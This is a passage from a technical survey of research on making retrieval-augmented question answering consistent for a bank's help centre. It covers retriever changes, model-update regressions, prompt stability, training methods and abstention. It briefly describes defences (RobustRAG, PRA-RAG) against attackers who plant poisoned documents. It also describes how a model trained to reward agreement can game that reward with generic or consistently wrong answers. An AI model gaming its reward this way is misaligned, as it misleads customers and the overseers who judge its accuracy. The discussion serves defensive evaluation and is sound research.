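The rate rises for two reasons. First, losing either passage is now enough to break a question. If a retriever had an independent 7% chance of losing each of two passages, it would lose both 0.5% of the time but at least one 13.5% of the time. Second, BM25 found all the evidence for far fewer questions, so each loss is a larger share of its successes. For BGE, the number of broken questions rose 2.3 times, while BM25 successes fell to 38% of their previous number.

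Retrieving more passages also helps less under the stricter rule. Even with 50 passages, the three retrievers lost between 8% and 12% of BM25's successes, compared with less than 1% when one passage was enough. A bank whose customers compare products or combine rules should label all the articles each question needs.

### Keeping some of the old retriever's results

The bank can reduce these losses by running both retrievers and combining their lists. The simplest method that Irankhah and Arif tested, rank alternation, takes the new retriever's first passage, then BM25's first, then the new retriever's second, and so on until it has *k* passages, skipping duplicates.

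Reciprocal rank fusion (RRF) gives each passage *d* a score based on its rank in each list:

$$\text{RRF}(d)=\sum_{r:\,d\in r}\frac{1}{60+\text{rank}_r(d)}$$

The sum covers the lists *r* that contain the passage, and the system keeps the *k* passages with the highest scores. If BM25 ranks a passage third and BGE ranks it 20th, its score is 1/63 + 1/80, or about 0.028. A passage that BGE ranks first but BM25 doesn't list gets 1/61, or about 0.016.

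With lists of 50 passages, the number Irankhah and Arif saved, the formula scores any passage in both lists above any passage in only one. A passage ranked last in both gets 2/110, or 0.018, which is more than the 0.016 for a passage ranked first in only one. If the lists share at least ten passages, fusion at *k* = 10 will therefore exclude everything that only one retriever found, including an article that the new retriever ranks first.

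The union keeps the full top *k* from both lists. It can't lose evidence that BM25 found, but it sends up to twice as many passages to the generator. The table compares the methods for BGE at *k* = 10, which means ten passages in total for every method except the union:

| Collection | Measure | BGE alone | Alternation | Fusion | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Broken | 97 | 48 | 23 | 0 |
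| | Net gain | 1,177 | 1,024 | 873 | 1,274 |
| HotpotQA | Broken | 143 | 40 | 24 | 0 |
| | Net gain | 604 | 669 | 677 | 747 |
| FiQA | Broken | 28 | 17 | 6 | 0 |
| | Net gain | 156 | 143 | 137 | 184 |

On Natural Questions, BGE alone fixed 1,274 questions and broke 97, for a net gain of 1,177. Fusion broke only 23 but fixed 896, which lowered the net gain to 873. Losing 378 fixes to avoid 74 breakages is worthwhile only if a broken answer harms the bank at least about five times as much as a missed improvement. On HotpotQA, fusion made only 46 fewer fixes and avoided 119 breakages, so its net gain was higher.

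BM25 trailed BGE by much more on Natural Questions, where it found evidence for 46% of questions, than on HotpotQA, where it found evidence for 88%. This probably explains the difference, because including a weak retriever's results pushes out more of the passages that only the strong one found.

The union has the best result in the table, but it can use up to 20 passages. On Natural Questions, BGE alone with 20 passages found evidence for 3,012 questions, compared with 2,874 for the union. The union's longer prompts are therefore justified only if the bank particularly wants to keep the old retriever's successes. Even if the union keeps every old passage, the longer prompts can change some answers.

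All three methods require the bank to keep both retrievers running. This takes few resources if the old one is a keyword index. Keeping an old embedding index permanently would mean storing two sets of embeddings and updating both whenever an article changes.

### Why a lost document need not mean a lost answer

Irankhah and Arif also checked whether lost evidence led to wrong answers. For each new retriever, they took the HotpotQA questions it had broken at *k* = 10 and an equal number of control questions for which both it and BM25 had found at least one relevant passage. The generator, Qwen2.5-7B, answered each question once with BM25's ten passages and once with the new retriever's.

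| Retriever | Broken questions whose answer went from right to wrong | Control questions whose answer went from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| BGE | 24 of 143 (16.8%) | 9 of 143 (6.3%) |
| E5 | 33 of 156 (21.2%) | 2 of 156 (1.3%) |
| SPLADE | 19 of 125 (15.2%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

Between 15% and 21% of the questions with lost evidence went from a right answer to a wrong one. The share is this low because the generator had already answered about four-fifths of these questions wrongly with BM25's passages. When it had answered correctly, it rarely managed without the missing passage, and 76 of the 79 right answers across the three retrievers became wrong.

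A stronger generator would probably have answered more of the questions correctly with BM25's passages, so more correct answers could have become wrong when the retriever changed. It might also answer more questions correctly without documents, or from passages that nobody had labelled as relevant. A bank can't count on either for questions about its private rules.

BGE preserved the evidence for 6,341 questions and lost it for only 143, so even the small percentages in the control group could represent many answers. If 6.3% of all the preserved questions went from right to wrong, as in the control group, about 400 answers would be lost, compared with 24 among the broken questions. This estimate is rough, since it relies on nine answers, and 14 answers in the same group improved. But it suggests that a bank checking only for missing articles would overlook most of the answers that a new retriever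 breaks. The control answers could have changed because the other passages or their order were different, or because the new retriever found only one of the passages the question needed.

### Predicting which answers a model update will break

Replacing the generator can make correct answers wrong even if every document stays the same. If the bank knew which answers were at risk, it could send those questions to a person or back to the old model. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) tested whether measurements taken while the models answer could identify these answers.

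The study covered five updates within families of open models, such as Llama 3 to 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 to 3, as well as the much larger step from Llama 2 to 3. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and always generated the most probable next token. They answered without retrieval, on benchmarks of multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), mathematics (GSM8K and MATH) and programming (HumanEval and MBPP).

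Some of the signals used only one model, such as its confidence. For multiple choice, confidence is the probability of the chosen option, and for longer answers it is the average log-probability of the tokens. Other signals compared the two versions. Likelihood drift, for example, measures how much less probable the new answer is under the old model:

$$\Delta=\text{NLL}_{\text{old}}(y_{\text{new}})-\text{NLL}_{\text{new}}(y_{\text{new}})$$

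Here *y*<sub>new</sub> is the new model's answer, and NLL is the average negative log-probability of its tokens, which is higher for less probable text. Sheng and Lu also compared the models' hidden states and their full probability distributions for each next token.

They scored each signal with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen broken answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen answer that isn't broken. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table gives the ranges across the five updates for the new model's confidence:

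| Test | Negative-flip rate (%) | AUROC, old answer known to be right | AUROC, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 24.7–29.3 | 0.82–0.85 | 0.59–0.63 |
| GPQA | 29.4–47.2 | 0.66–0.75 | 0.54–0.60 |
| GSM8K | 2.6–23.6 | 0.62–0.78 | 0.57–0.76 |
| MATH | 5.2–55.2 | 0.57–0.68 | 0.51–0.63 |
| HumanEval | 10.4–25.4 | 0.61–0.81 | 0.55–0.79 |
| MBPP | 10.1–14.0 | 0.62–0.81 | 0.57–0.61 |

Confidence worked well on MMLU-Pro when Sheng and Lu considered only questions that the old model had answered correctly. But a bank doesn't know whether the old model would have answered a new customer's question correctly. When they included all questions, the scores fell to about 0.6, probably because low confidence also marks questions that both versions get wrong. The drop was small on GSM8K for the updates where the old model was right about most questions, so it might also be small for a bank whose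 system makes few mistakes.

To test the other signals, Sheng and Lu added each one to a simple predictor that already used the new model's confidence. Likelihood drift improved predictions for three of the five updates on MATH and HumanEval and four on MBPP, but made them worse for others. It added little for most updates on GSM8K. Combining several signals that compare the versions rarely worked better than using the best one alone. The programming results are uncertain because some updates broke only 10 to 17 HumanEval answers.

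On multiple-choice questions, the difference between the two models' probabilities for the options mostly detects that the answer has changed, which the bank could see by comparing the two answers. This signal had an AUROC of up to 1.00 when the old answer was known to be right, but in that case any different answer from the new model must be wrong.

The old model's low confidence identified broken answers fairly well on MMLU-Pro, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.84, but less well on HumanEval, with AUROCs of 0.44 to 0.64. An update can break answers that the old model gave confidently, so a bank that retests only the questions with the lowest confidence will miss some broken answers.

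Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In one mathematics test, choosing questions by the new model's confidence caught 40% of the negative flips, and choosing them by a signal that compared the two versions caught 27%. In one programming test, confidence caught none and a comparison signal caught 29%, which raised accuracy by 1.8 points, or about three questions. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results. In the other two examples, using a comparison signal left accuracy unchanged or slightly lower, because the old model also replaced some right answers with wrong ones.

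A bank would therefore have trouble relying on any of these signals to protect its customers. Many require access to a model's internal calculations, which providers of rented models don't usually allow, and comparing versions means running both. To find out which signal works for its own questions and update, the bank would also need a labelled test of both versions. It can use that test to find broken answers directly, then run both versions on a sample of recent customer questions and have staff read the answers that differ.

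## Making answers more consistent

Once the bank knows which answers are unstable, it can change the prompt, combine several answers to each question, or train the generator. A new prompt usually adds little computation, while combining answers takes several model calls per question. Training requires access to the model itself, which the bank may not have if it rents the model. Any of these methods can make answers more consistent but less accurate, so the bank has to measure both consistency and accuracy.

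### Drafting an answer without documents first

One simple method is to ask the model each question twice. The model first writes a closed-book draft, without any documents, and then answers again with both the draft and the retrieved documents in the prompt. Cao and colleagues tested this in a newer version of their study, with 1,891 questions and 11 models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The draft generally made the models slightly more robust to changes in the number and order of documents. Cao and colleagues explain that it works as an anchor, which reduces variation in the final answer.

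Anchoring on the draft also makes models rely less on the documents. For every model outside the Claude family, the highest accuracy across retrieval depths was lower with the draft than without it. Llama-3.3-70B's average accuracy fell sharply, while GPT-5's hardly changed.

Some of the gain in robustness may come from the way the study measures it. A model that just repeated its draft would never do worse than its closed-book answer, and it would answer the same way at every depth and in every order. It would get perfect scores on all three robustness measures without using a single document. Cao and colleagues therefore also multiply robustness by average accuracy *A*:

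$$\text{PWR}=(\text{NDR}\times\text{RSR}\times\text{ROR})^{1/3}\times A$$

A perfectly robust system with 40% accuracy scores 0.40 on this measure, below the 0.51 of a system with a robustness of 0.85 and 60% accuracy. GPT-5's score rose with the draft, and Llama-3.3-70B's low accuracy lowered its score.

Drafting an answer without documents takes only one extra model call. But for questions about the bank's own rules, the draft would be a guess, and it would bias the final answer.

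Cao and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned and how they received documents. Turning reasoning off, or down to its minimum, made GPT and Qwen models clearly less robust, even on questions that need only one passage. Presenting the documents as the output of a search tool made Claude models more robust and more accurate. When the search tool was optional, Claude and Gemini models called it more than 99% of the time, but GPT-5 called it only 33% of the time. A bank whose answers must come from its own articles should make the search compulsory.

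### Choosing a prompt for stability as well as accuracy

People who tune prompts usually keep the most accurate one. In *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) also measured how often predictions changed when they reworded the prompt (the flip rate). With Llama 3 70B, prompts with similar accuracy had very different flip rates.

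Their procedure starts with a prompt and a set of labelled examples. A language model writes rewordings of the prompt, and the tester runs all the versions and calculates the flip rate, the share of predictions that change between the original prompt and a rewording. A language model then sees the examples that flipped or were wrong and proposes new prompts. Each candidate *P* gets a score:

$$J(P)=\lambda_{\text{perf}}\times\text{accuracy}-\lambda_{\text{stab}}\times\text{flip rate}$$

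The best candidate replaces the current prompt if its score is higher, and the process repeats until several rounds bring no improvement.

Kolbeinsson and colleagues compared prompts chosen for accuracy alone with prompts chosen for both, giving accuracy and stability equal weights of 0.5. The models had to decide whether a patient's record supported an instruction, whether a response to such an instruction was correct, and which type of multiple sclerosis a note documented. The evidence was already in the prompt, so there was no retriever. These are the results in percent:

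| Task | Model | Flip rate, accuracy only | Flip rate, both | Accuracy, accuracy only | Accuracy, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction supported | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 4.7 | 82.7 | 78.7 |
| | Llama-4 Maverick | 30.9 | 3.6 | 63.3 | 52.7 |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 24.9 | 24.2 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| Response correct | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.9 | 1.8 | 68.0 | 65.3 |
| | Llama-4 Maverick | 22.9 | 16.9 | 60.7 | 57.3 |
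| | GPT-OSS-20B | 45.3 | 26.2 | 58.0 | 53.3 |
| Type of sclerosis | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 83.3 | 84.0 |
| | Llama-4 Maverick | 22.0 | 19.6 | 76.7 | 68.0 |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 17.1 | 15.6 | 87.3 | 88.0 |

The flip rate fell in eight of the nine cases, and accuracy fell in seven. On average, the flip rate went from 20.8% to 13.4% and accuracy from 71.7% to 68.0%. Each figure is an average of three runs on the same 50 examples, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance.

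The largest improvement in stability looks suspicious. Llama-4 Maverick's flip rate on the first task fell from 30.9% to 3.6%, but its accuracy fell to 52.7% on a yes-or-no question. A prompt that led the model to say "yes" almost every time could produce figures like these, so a tester should check the mix of answers. The model's score under the scoring formula still improved from 0.16 to 0.25. A bank could avoid sacrificing accuracy for stability in this way by setting a minimum accuracy and choosing the most stable prompt above it.

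The method also protects against edits to the bank's instructions, whereas customers reword their questions. Kolbeinsson and colleagues had in mind hospitals where several teams adapt one prompt. For a customer chat, the bank could run the same procedure but measure flips across reworded questions. All the extra work happens while choosing the prompt, and answering customers takes no more computation than before unless the new prompt is longer.

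### Voting over several document orders

Another option is to put the same articles into several prompts in different orders and give the customer the most common answer. Suppose a question has two plausible answers and the model gets it right in 70% of orders. A vote over three random orders will be right 78% of the time. If the model gets it right in only 40% of orders, the vote will be right 35% of the time. Voting makes the model's most frequent answer more consistent, even when that answer is wrong.

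This may be why voting over six orders raised accuracy by only about one percentage point in the test by Paruchuri and colleagues. The bank could run the six calls at the same time to avoid a long wait, but it would still pay for all of them. For long answers, it would also need an LLM judge to decide which ones agree before counting votes.

A simpler option is to sort the retrieved articles by a fixed rule, such as article number, before adding them to the prompt. If two wordings of a question retrieve the same articles in different orders, the generator would then receive them in the same order. Cuconasu and colleagues found that no planned order of five passages was significantly better than a random one, so sorting should not lower average accuracy much. Sorting doesn't help when two wordings retrieve different articles. The bank should also check for negative flips before it switches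 to the new order.

### Answering from each document separately

A bad document can affect how the model reads the others in the same prompt. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose RobustRAG in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. It prevents this by having the model answer from each document separately and then combining the answers. They designed it to defend against attackers who plant documents, but an outdated document can do the same kind of harm.

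For some questions, this method comes with a guarantee. The simplest version uses a majority vote among a fixed set of possible answers. Suppose the bank retrieves ten articles and wants protection against one bad article that pushes the lowest-ranked one off the list. The model reads the other nine one at a time and answers "30 days" from four, "90 days" from two and "I don't know" from three. The bad article can raise "90 days" only to three votes, so the answer remains "30 days" whatever that article contains.

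In general, the winning answer's lead among the good documents has to be larger than the number of bad documents. If a bad edit can affect any of the ten articles, the lead has to be more than twice the number of bad documents, because each edit could take a vote away from "30 days" and add one for "90 days".

Ordinary answers are harder to count, since "30 days" and "It takes 30 days" are different strings. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts how many answers contain each one, and drops those below a cut-off. The model then writes the final answer from the question and the remaining keywords, without any documents. To check the guarantee, the tester works out which keywords a bad document could push above or below the cut-off, runs the model on every possible combination, and takes the worst result. Another version, meant for long answers, adds up each possible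 next token's probabilities across the separate prompts. It needs access to those probabilities, which not every provider offers.

On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG was right 71% of the time when nobody tampered with the documents, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that RobustRAG's answer would stay correct under any attack of the size they allowed, usually one bad passage out of ten. Across their experiments, RobustRAG cut the success rate of known attacks from over 90% to about 10%. They tested it with Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, which are all old models now.

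RobustRAG's proof of accuracy covers only questions where the good documents already lead to the right answer by a wide enough margin. *RAGSentinel* (2026), which presents a newer defence, overstates this by describing RobustRAG as proving that accurate responses are always returned. Checking whether the proof covers a question also requires the correct answer, so the bank can calculate a guaranteed accuracy for its test set but can't promise a particular customer that an answer is right.

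Answering from each document separately also removes the effect of document order. If each prompt contains one document and the system sorts the keywords alphabetically, as RobustRAG does, reordering the documents can't change the final prompt, though run-to-run variation still can.

However, the method needs eleven calls for ten documents, one for each document and one to write the final answer. It also works badly when a question requires combining two articles, such as to compare two accounts. Putting several documents in each group helps, but one bad document can then spoil the answer from its whole group, and there are fewer other groups to offset it. Putting all ten in one group is the same as ordinary RAG.

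The biggest problem for the bank is that the guarantee depends on useful documents outnumbering bad ones. Many of the bank's rules probably appear in only one current article. If that article says "14 days" and three old ones still say "30 days", a vote will reliably give customers the wrong period. Deleting the old articles would work much better.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, try to avoid the repeated model calls by combining documents before generation. Their method forms every possible subset of *n* documents from the *K* retrieved ones and represents each subset by its documents' embeddings. It then looks for the subset at the centre of the tightest cluster that contains more than half of all subsets. If *ε* documents are bad, the subsets without a bad document are in the majority when

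$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n}>\frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}$$

Ten documents can form 45 subsets of two. If two documents are bad, 28 of the subsets contain no bad document, which is a majority, but if three are bad, only 21 do. With 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned on MS MARCO, a set of real search queries, the method was 71% accurate and the attacks succeeded 1% of the time.

Tan and colleagues prove a limit on how far bad documents can move the combined embedding, but this guarantee is weaker than RobustRAG's in one important way, because a small move can still change the answer. An article that says "30 days" may have almost the same embedding as one that says "90 days". Choosing a clean subset also depends on the assumption that good and bad texts are far enough apart.

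Other defences use the model's own knowledge to detect bad documents. Tan and colleagues point out that these defences work poorly when the model has little knowledge of the subject, as would be the case for most of the bank's private rules.

### Declining to answer

If the evidence is missing or the answers keep changing, the system can abstain and pass the question to a person. RobustRAG does part of this by letting the model reply "I don't know" for any document and leaving those replies out of the count. A bank could also require agreement, for example by having the system answer only when it reaches the same result with the documents in three different orders.

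The earlier question has two plausible answers and a 70% chance of being answered correctly in each order. If errors in different orders are independent, all three answers will be right 34.3% of the time and all three will be wrong 2.7% of the time. The system would then answer in 37% of cases, be right in 93% of those, and send the other 63% of cases to staff. In practice, a model that misreads an article in one order will often misread it in another, so more of the agreed answers will be wrong.

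Using the model's confidence would avoid the extra calls, but confidence is a weak guide to stability. For one small medical model, Kolbeinsson and colleagues found that the gap in probability between the two most likely labels correlated only weakly with stability under reworded prompts (a correlation of 0.20, not quite statistically significant).

Declining to answer can also create a new kind of inconsistency. When a question is close to the threshold, one customer may get an answer while another, who words it differently, gets a refusal. This is usually less harmful than two conflicting answers. The bank should still count refusals separately, so that frequent refusals aren't mistaken for consistency.

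### Training for agreement between rewordings

*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* trains the generator to give the same answer to different wordings of a question, even when each wording retrieves different documents. Its method, Con-RAG, uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

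For each question, the model answers *n* wordings *g* times each. The reward for answer *j* to wording *i* is its average similarity to all the answers to the other wordings:

$$r_{ij}=\frac{1}{(n-1)g}\sum_{u\ne i}\sum_{m=1}^{g}\mathrm{sim}(o_{ij},o_{um})$$

Here *o<sub>ij</sub>* is the answer itself. Suppose the model answers three wordings of the savings question twice each, and similarity is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise:

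| Wording | Answer | Matches among answers to the other wordings | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 days | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 90 days | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 30 days | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 30 days | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 days | 3 of 4 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 90 days | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |

Training compares each answer's reward with the average reward for answers to the same wording. For wordings 1 and 3, this makes "30 days" more likely and "90 days" less likely. For wording 2, both answers have the same reward, so training doesn't change how likely either one is.

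This calculation doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so if the right answer is "90 days", training makes the model less likely to give it. When reference answers are available, the paper adds a reward for accuracy. With 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, "90 days" would get a total of 1.25 for wording 1, and "30 days" would get 0.75. Training would then favour the right answer even though it is in the minority.

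The rewards use BLEU for similarity and token F1 for accuracy. Both are quick to calculate, but they give partial credit to contradictory answers such as "30 days" and "90 days", so a bank that needs numbers to be right might want to check them separately.

The paper used six wordings of each question and four answers to each wording. Comparing every answer with all the answers to the other wordings would take 480 comparisons per question. Comparing each with only three of them, chosen at random, reduced this to 72. Training took four passes over the data on eight A100 processors, but the trained model needs no extra calls to answer a customer.

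The table shows the end-to-end consistency and accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, in percent, before and after training. The measures are the same ones the paper uses for untrained systems.

| Dataset | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.8 | 91.3 | 56 | 77 |
| HotpotQA | 62.5 | 73.6 | 37 | 45 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 65.5 | 77.8 | 28 | 39 |
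| MuSiQue | 48.2 | 72.3 | 8 | 23 |
| ELI5 | 62.8 | 72.7 | 74 | 78 |
| Natural Questions | 53.2 | 59.3 | 61 | 59 |

Consistency rose on every dataset. The rise in accuracy on TriviaQA is partly due to a change in style, because exact match marks an answer wrong if it has extra words. Exact match rose by 21 points, while the share of answers that contained the reference rose by 9 points, from 74% to 83%. The small changes in accuracy on ELI5 and Natural Questions could easily be due to chance, because the test sets are small.

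Agreement and accuracy rewards seem to help in different ways. On TriviaQA with the smaller Qwen-2.5-3B, an accuracy reward alone raised consistency from 73.0% to 75.0%, and an agreement reward alone raised it to 79.0%. Using both raised it to 81.8% and gave the highest accuracy. The agreement reward alone also raised exact match from 42.0% to 51.5%. The paper suggests that correct answers are more likely than invented ones to recur across different wordings and documents.

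Training the generator doesn't remove the need for better retrieval. On Natural Questions, training helped most on questions whose different wordings retrieved mostly different documents, raising consistency from 41.5% to 55.2%. On those same questions, the trained model reached 74.8% when every wording received the same documents. About two in five pairs of answers on this dataset still disagreed after training.

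### How rewarding agreement can go wrong

A model rewarded for agreement between its answers can most easily earn that reward by giving a generic answer to every question. For example, "Please contact customer services" would match itself across all wordings of a question and get the highest possible reward. A reward for accuracy discourages this, but open-ended questions often have no single reference answer to score against.

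For ELI5 and Natural Questions, where Con-RAG had only the agreement reward, the paper added a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is a KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's token probabilities have moved from the original ones. Training then aims for a high value of

$$\text{reward}-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{trained}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{original}})$$

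where *β* sets the strength of the penalty and was 0.05. If the original model would rarely send a customer with a simple question to customer services, doing so every time becomes costly. A larger *β* gives more protection but leaves less room for consistency to improve.

The paper recommends choosing *β* by judged accuracy on separate questions, because the training reward keeps rising as *β* gets smaller. It also lists warning signs, such as answers getting shorter, or sharing more words while a judge finds less agreement in their content. A model trained to copy reference answers showed the second pattern on Natural Questions. Its word overlap rose from 14.2 to 37.1, but judged consistency fell from 53.2% to 36.2% and judged accuracy from 61% to 22%.

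The paper also checked whether the models had only learned a few stock answers, which should fail on new questions, by training on one long-answer dataset and testing on the other. On ELI5, the model trained on Natural Questions was as accurate as the untrained one (74%) and more consistent (69.5% against 62.8%). When the model was trained on ELI5 and tested on Natural Questions, consistency rose by 3.6 points and accuracy fell by 4 points.

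The penalty can't prevent answers that are specific, consistent and wrong. If the original model answers "30 days" for most wordings when the right answer is "14 days", giving that answer for all of them is only a small change. On MuSiQue, 72.3% of pairs agreed after training, but only 25% of answers to the original questions contained the reference answer. If accuracy on the reworded questions was similar, at least 47% of pairs agreed on an answer marked wrong. The same calculation gives at least 37% before training. After training, the model was right more often, but probably also consistently wrong more often.

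The paper argues that consistent wrong answers are better than inconsistent ones, because contradictory answers are harder to predict. This may be true for staff who look for faults, since a repeated error is easier to find and fix. It's less convincing for customers because, as the paper acknowledges, a consistently wrong system can seem more authoritative. The bank should therefore count, before and after training, how many test questions get the same wrong answer under every wording.

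Con-RAG rewards the model for giving the same answer when the documents differ, which could teach it to rely less on them. This is another risk for a bank whose rules change, so the bank should repeat its directional tests after training.

### Training on different document orders

Zhang and colleagues built Stable-RAG on their study of 120 document orders. This three-stage method trains a model to give the right answer whatever order the documents are in.

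First, the software groups the model's hidden states across all 120 orders, as in that study, and generates one answer from the middle of each group instead of one for every order. This cut the work of producing and labelling answers to about a third, but the model still has to read all 120 prompts.

Next, the software compares these answers with the reference and builds pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer:

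| Answers across the orders | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All right | No pair | No pair |
| Some right, some wrong | Most common right answer | Most common wrong answer |
| All wrong, answer in the documents | Reference answer | "I don't know" |
| All wrong, answer not in the documents | "I don't know" | Most common wrong answer |

The last stage is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely. For a prompt *x* with preferred answer *y<sub>w</sub>* and rejected answer *y<sub>l</sub>*, the training loss is

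$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where *π* is the model in training, *π*<sub>0</sub> is the original model, and *σ* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, compared with the original model. Unlike Con-RAG's agreement reward, this needs a reference answer for every training question.

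Averaged over three datasets and two retrievers, the share of answers containing the reference answer rose from 45.7% to 52.3% for Llama-3-8B and from 48.1% to 50.3% for Qwen3-8B. Much of Llama's gain came from preference training in general. Ordinary DPO, which does not compare document orders, averaged 50.3%, so comparing orders added about two points. On HotpotQA with one of the retrievers, ordinary DPO did slightly better than the version that compares orders.

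Sensitivity to order also fell. The rate at which reordering the other documents led to wrong answers dropped from 50.8% to 28.3% when the gold document came first, but only from 84.4% to 73.0% when it came last. Pos2Distill, an older method that trains a model to use documents equally well in any position, reduced these rates almost as much (to 29.5% and 73.2%). Stable-RAG's main advantage over Pos2Distill is higher accuracy.

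The training also taught the model to decline some questions, but not many. Zhang and colleagues tested 1,000 questions that the original model could not answer and the documents had no evidence for, and the trained model said "I don't know" to 21.8% of them. Training without the pairs that prefer "I don't know" reduced the rate to 0.5% or less. Leaving out the pairs from partly correct questions raised the rate to 35.1% but lowered average accuracy with one retriever from 53.0% to 42.5%. A bank that needs reliable refusals would still need another way to check for evidence.

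Training took fairly little compute, about two hours per pass over the data on two processors, and answering takes no extra calls. The number of documents is a harder limit. Five documents can be arranged in 120 orders, but ten can be arranged in more than 3.6 million, so a bank that wants to train with ten would have to sample the orders.

### Applying the training results to larger models

Con-RAG's results come from models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Stable-RAG's main results come from two models with 8 billion. Larger models are usually less sensitive to wording and order, so training has less inconsistency to remove and the gains could be smaller. A 13-point rise on TriviaQA may not carry over to a leading model.

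A bank that runs its own small model has the most to gain from training, provided it can collect enough questions. Zhang and colleagues found that results levelled off at around 15,000 training examples and were much worse with 1,000. A help centre with a few hundred articles may not provide that many different questions. However, Stable-RAG and Con-RAG both kept some of their benefit on datasets not used in their training, so the bank could train on public questions and then test on its own.

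## Deciding whether a system is consistent enough to deploy

Even after the bank improves its prompt or trains its generator, some questions will get different answers on different runs, and the bank has to decide whether customers can use the system anyway. Disagreement between answers is a sign that one of them may be wrong, but agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, because a system can repeat the same mistake every time.

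### Disagreement as a warning sign

How much the bank learns from agreement depends on how often the system is consistently wrong. Suppose the system gives customers the right answer to 800 of 1,000 questions. The bank runs each question two more times with different searches, and all three answers agree for 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones:

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
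| All three runs agree | 720 | 80 | 10% |
| Some runs disagree | 80 | 120 | 60% |

Staff who review the 200 questions with disagreement will find 120 wrong answers. They will miss the other 80 wrong answers, which look as stable as the right ones.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2025) tested how well disagreement separates right from wrong answers in systems that search several times while they reason. Its method, R2C, lets the system answer normally, then produces ten more answers, changing one step each time. It may reword a search, tell the model that the documents found so far are unhelpful, or have the model check its final answer against a summary of the documents. The confidence score is the share of the ten answers that match the original, so eight matches give 0.8.

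They compared R2C with simpler ways of producing the extra answers, using five systems and 500 questions from each of three datasets. The generator was Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one:

| How the method produces the extra answers | Different documents found | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
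| Keep the documents and redo the last step | 5.8 | 0.71 |
| Start again from the question | 15.4 | 0.74 |
| Start again from a random step | 16.4 | 0.77 |
| R2C | 24.7 | 0.82 |

The methods that found more varied documents gave better warnings, probably because comparing answers that all come from the same documents can't reveal a bad search. But R2C also has the model check its own answer, so the variety of documents may not explain all of its advantage. Scores based only on the model's token probabilities were mostly much worse, averaging between 0.46 and 0.58 for the four untrained methods.

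An AUROC of 0.82 still leaves many errors. Soudani and colleagues also had the systems decline to answer when confidence was below 0.9, and counted how often this was the right decision. For Search-R1, the most accurate of the five systems, we can compare the result with a system that declines every question (all figures in percent):

| Dataset | Accuracy when always answering | Right decisions with R2C | Right decisions when always declining |
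|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 41.6 | 77.0 | 58.4 |
| HotpotQA | 41.4 | 73.4 | 58.6 |
| MuSiQue | 16.0 | 84.4 | 84.0 |

The signal was almost useless on MuSiQue, even though the score looks best there, because declining every question would have done about as well. It helped a lot on the other two datasets. A bank should also compare the signal against a simple baseline on its own questions, where the obvious choice is probably a system that always answers.

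*Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) instead estimates the chance of an error from how useful each retrieved passage is for answering the question. This could catch a wrong answer that stays the same in every run because no search finds the right article. It would probably miss errors caused by an outdated article, which looks as useful as a current one.

### What users do with inconsistent answers

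Customers don't see a confidence score unless the bank shows them one, but they may notice when an answer contradicts itself. Ideally, noticing a contradiction would make them rely less on wrong answers without reducing their reliance on right ones.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied 308 people's reliance on an AI's answers. They chose 12 factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. In a pilot study, fewer than half of the people had answered each question correctly. Each participant answered eight questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, whose answers were wrong half the time. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but not search elsewhere, and nobody told them whether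 Theta was right.

The table shows the percentage of participants' answers that matched Theta's. The last column averages their accuracy over Theta's right and wrong answers.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 | 44.5 |
| Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 47.7 |
| Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 52.6 |
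| Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 | 51.5 |

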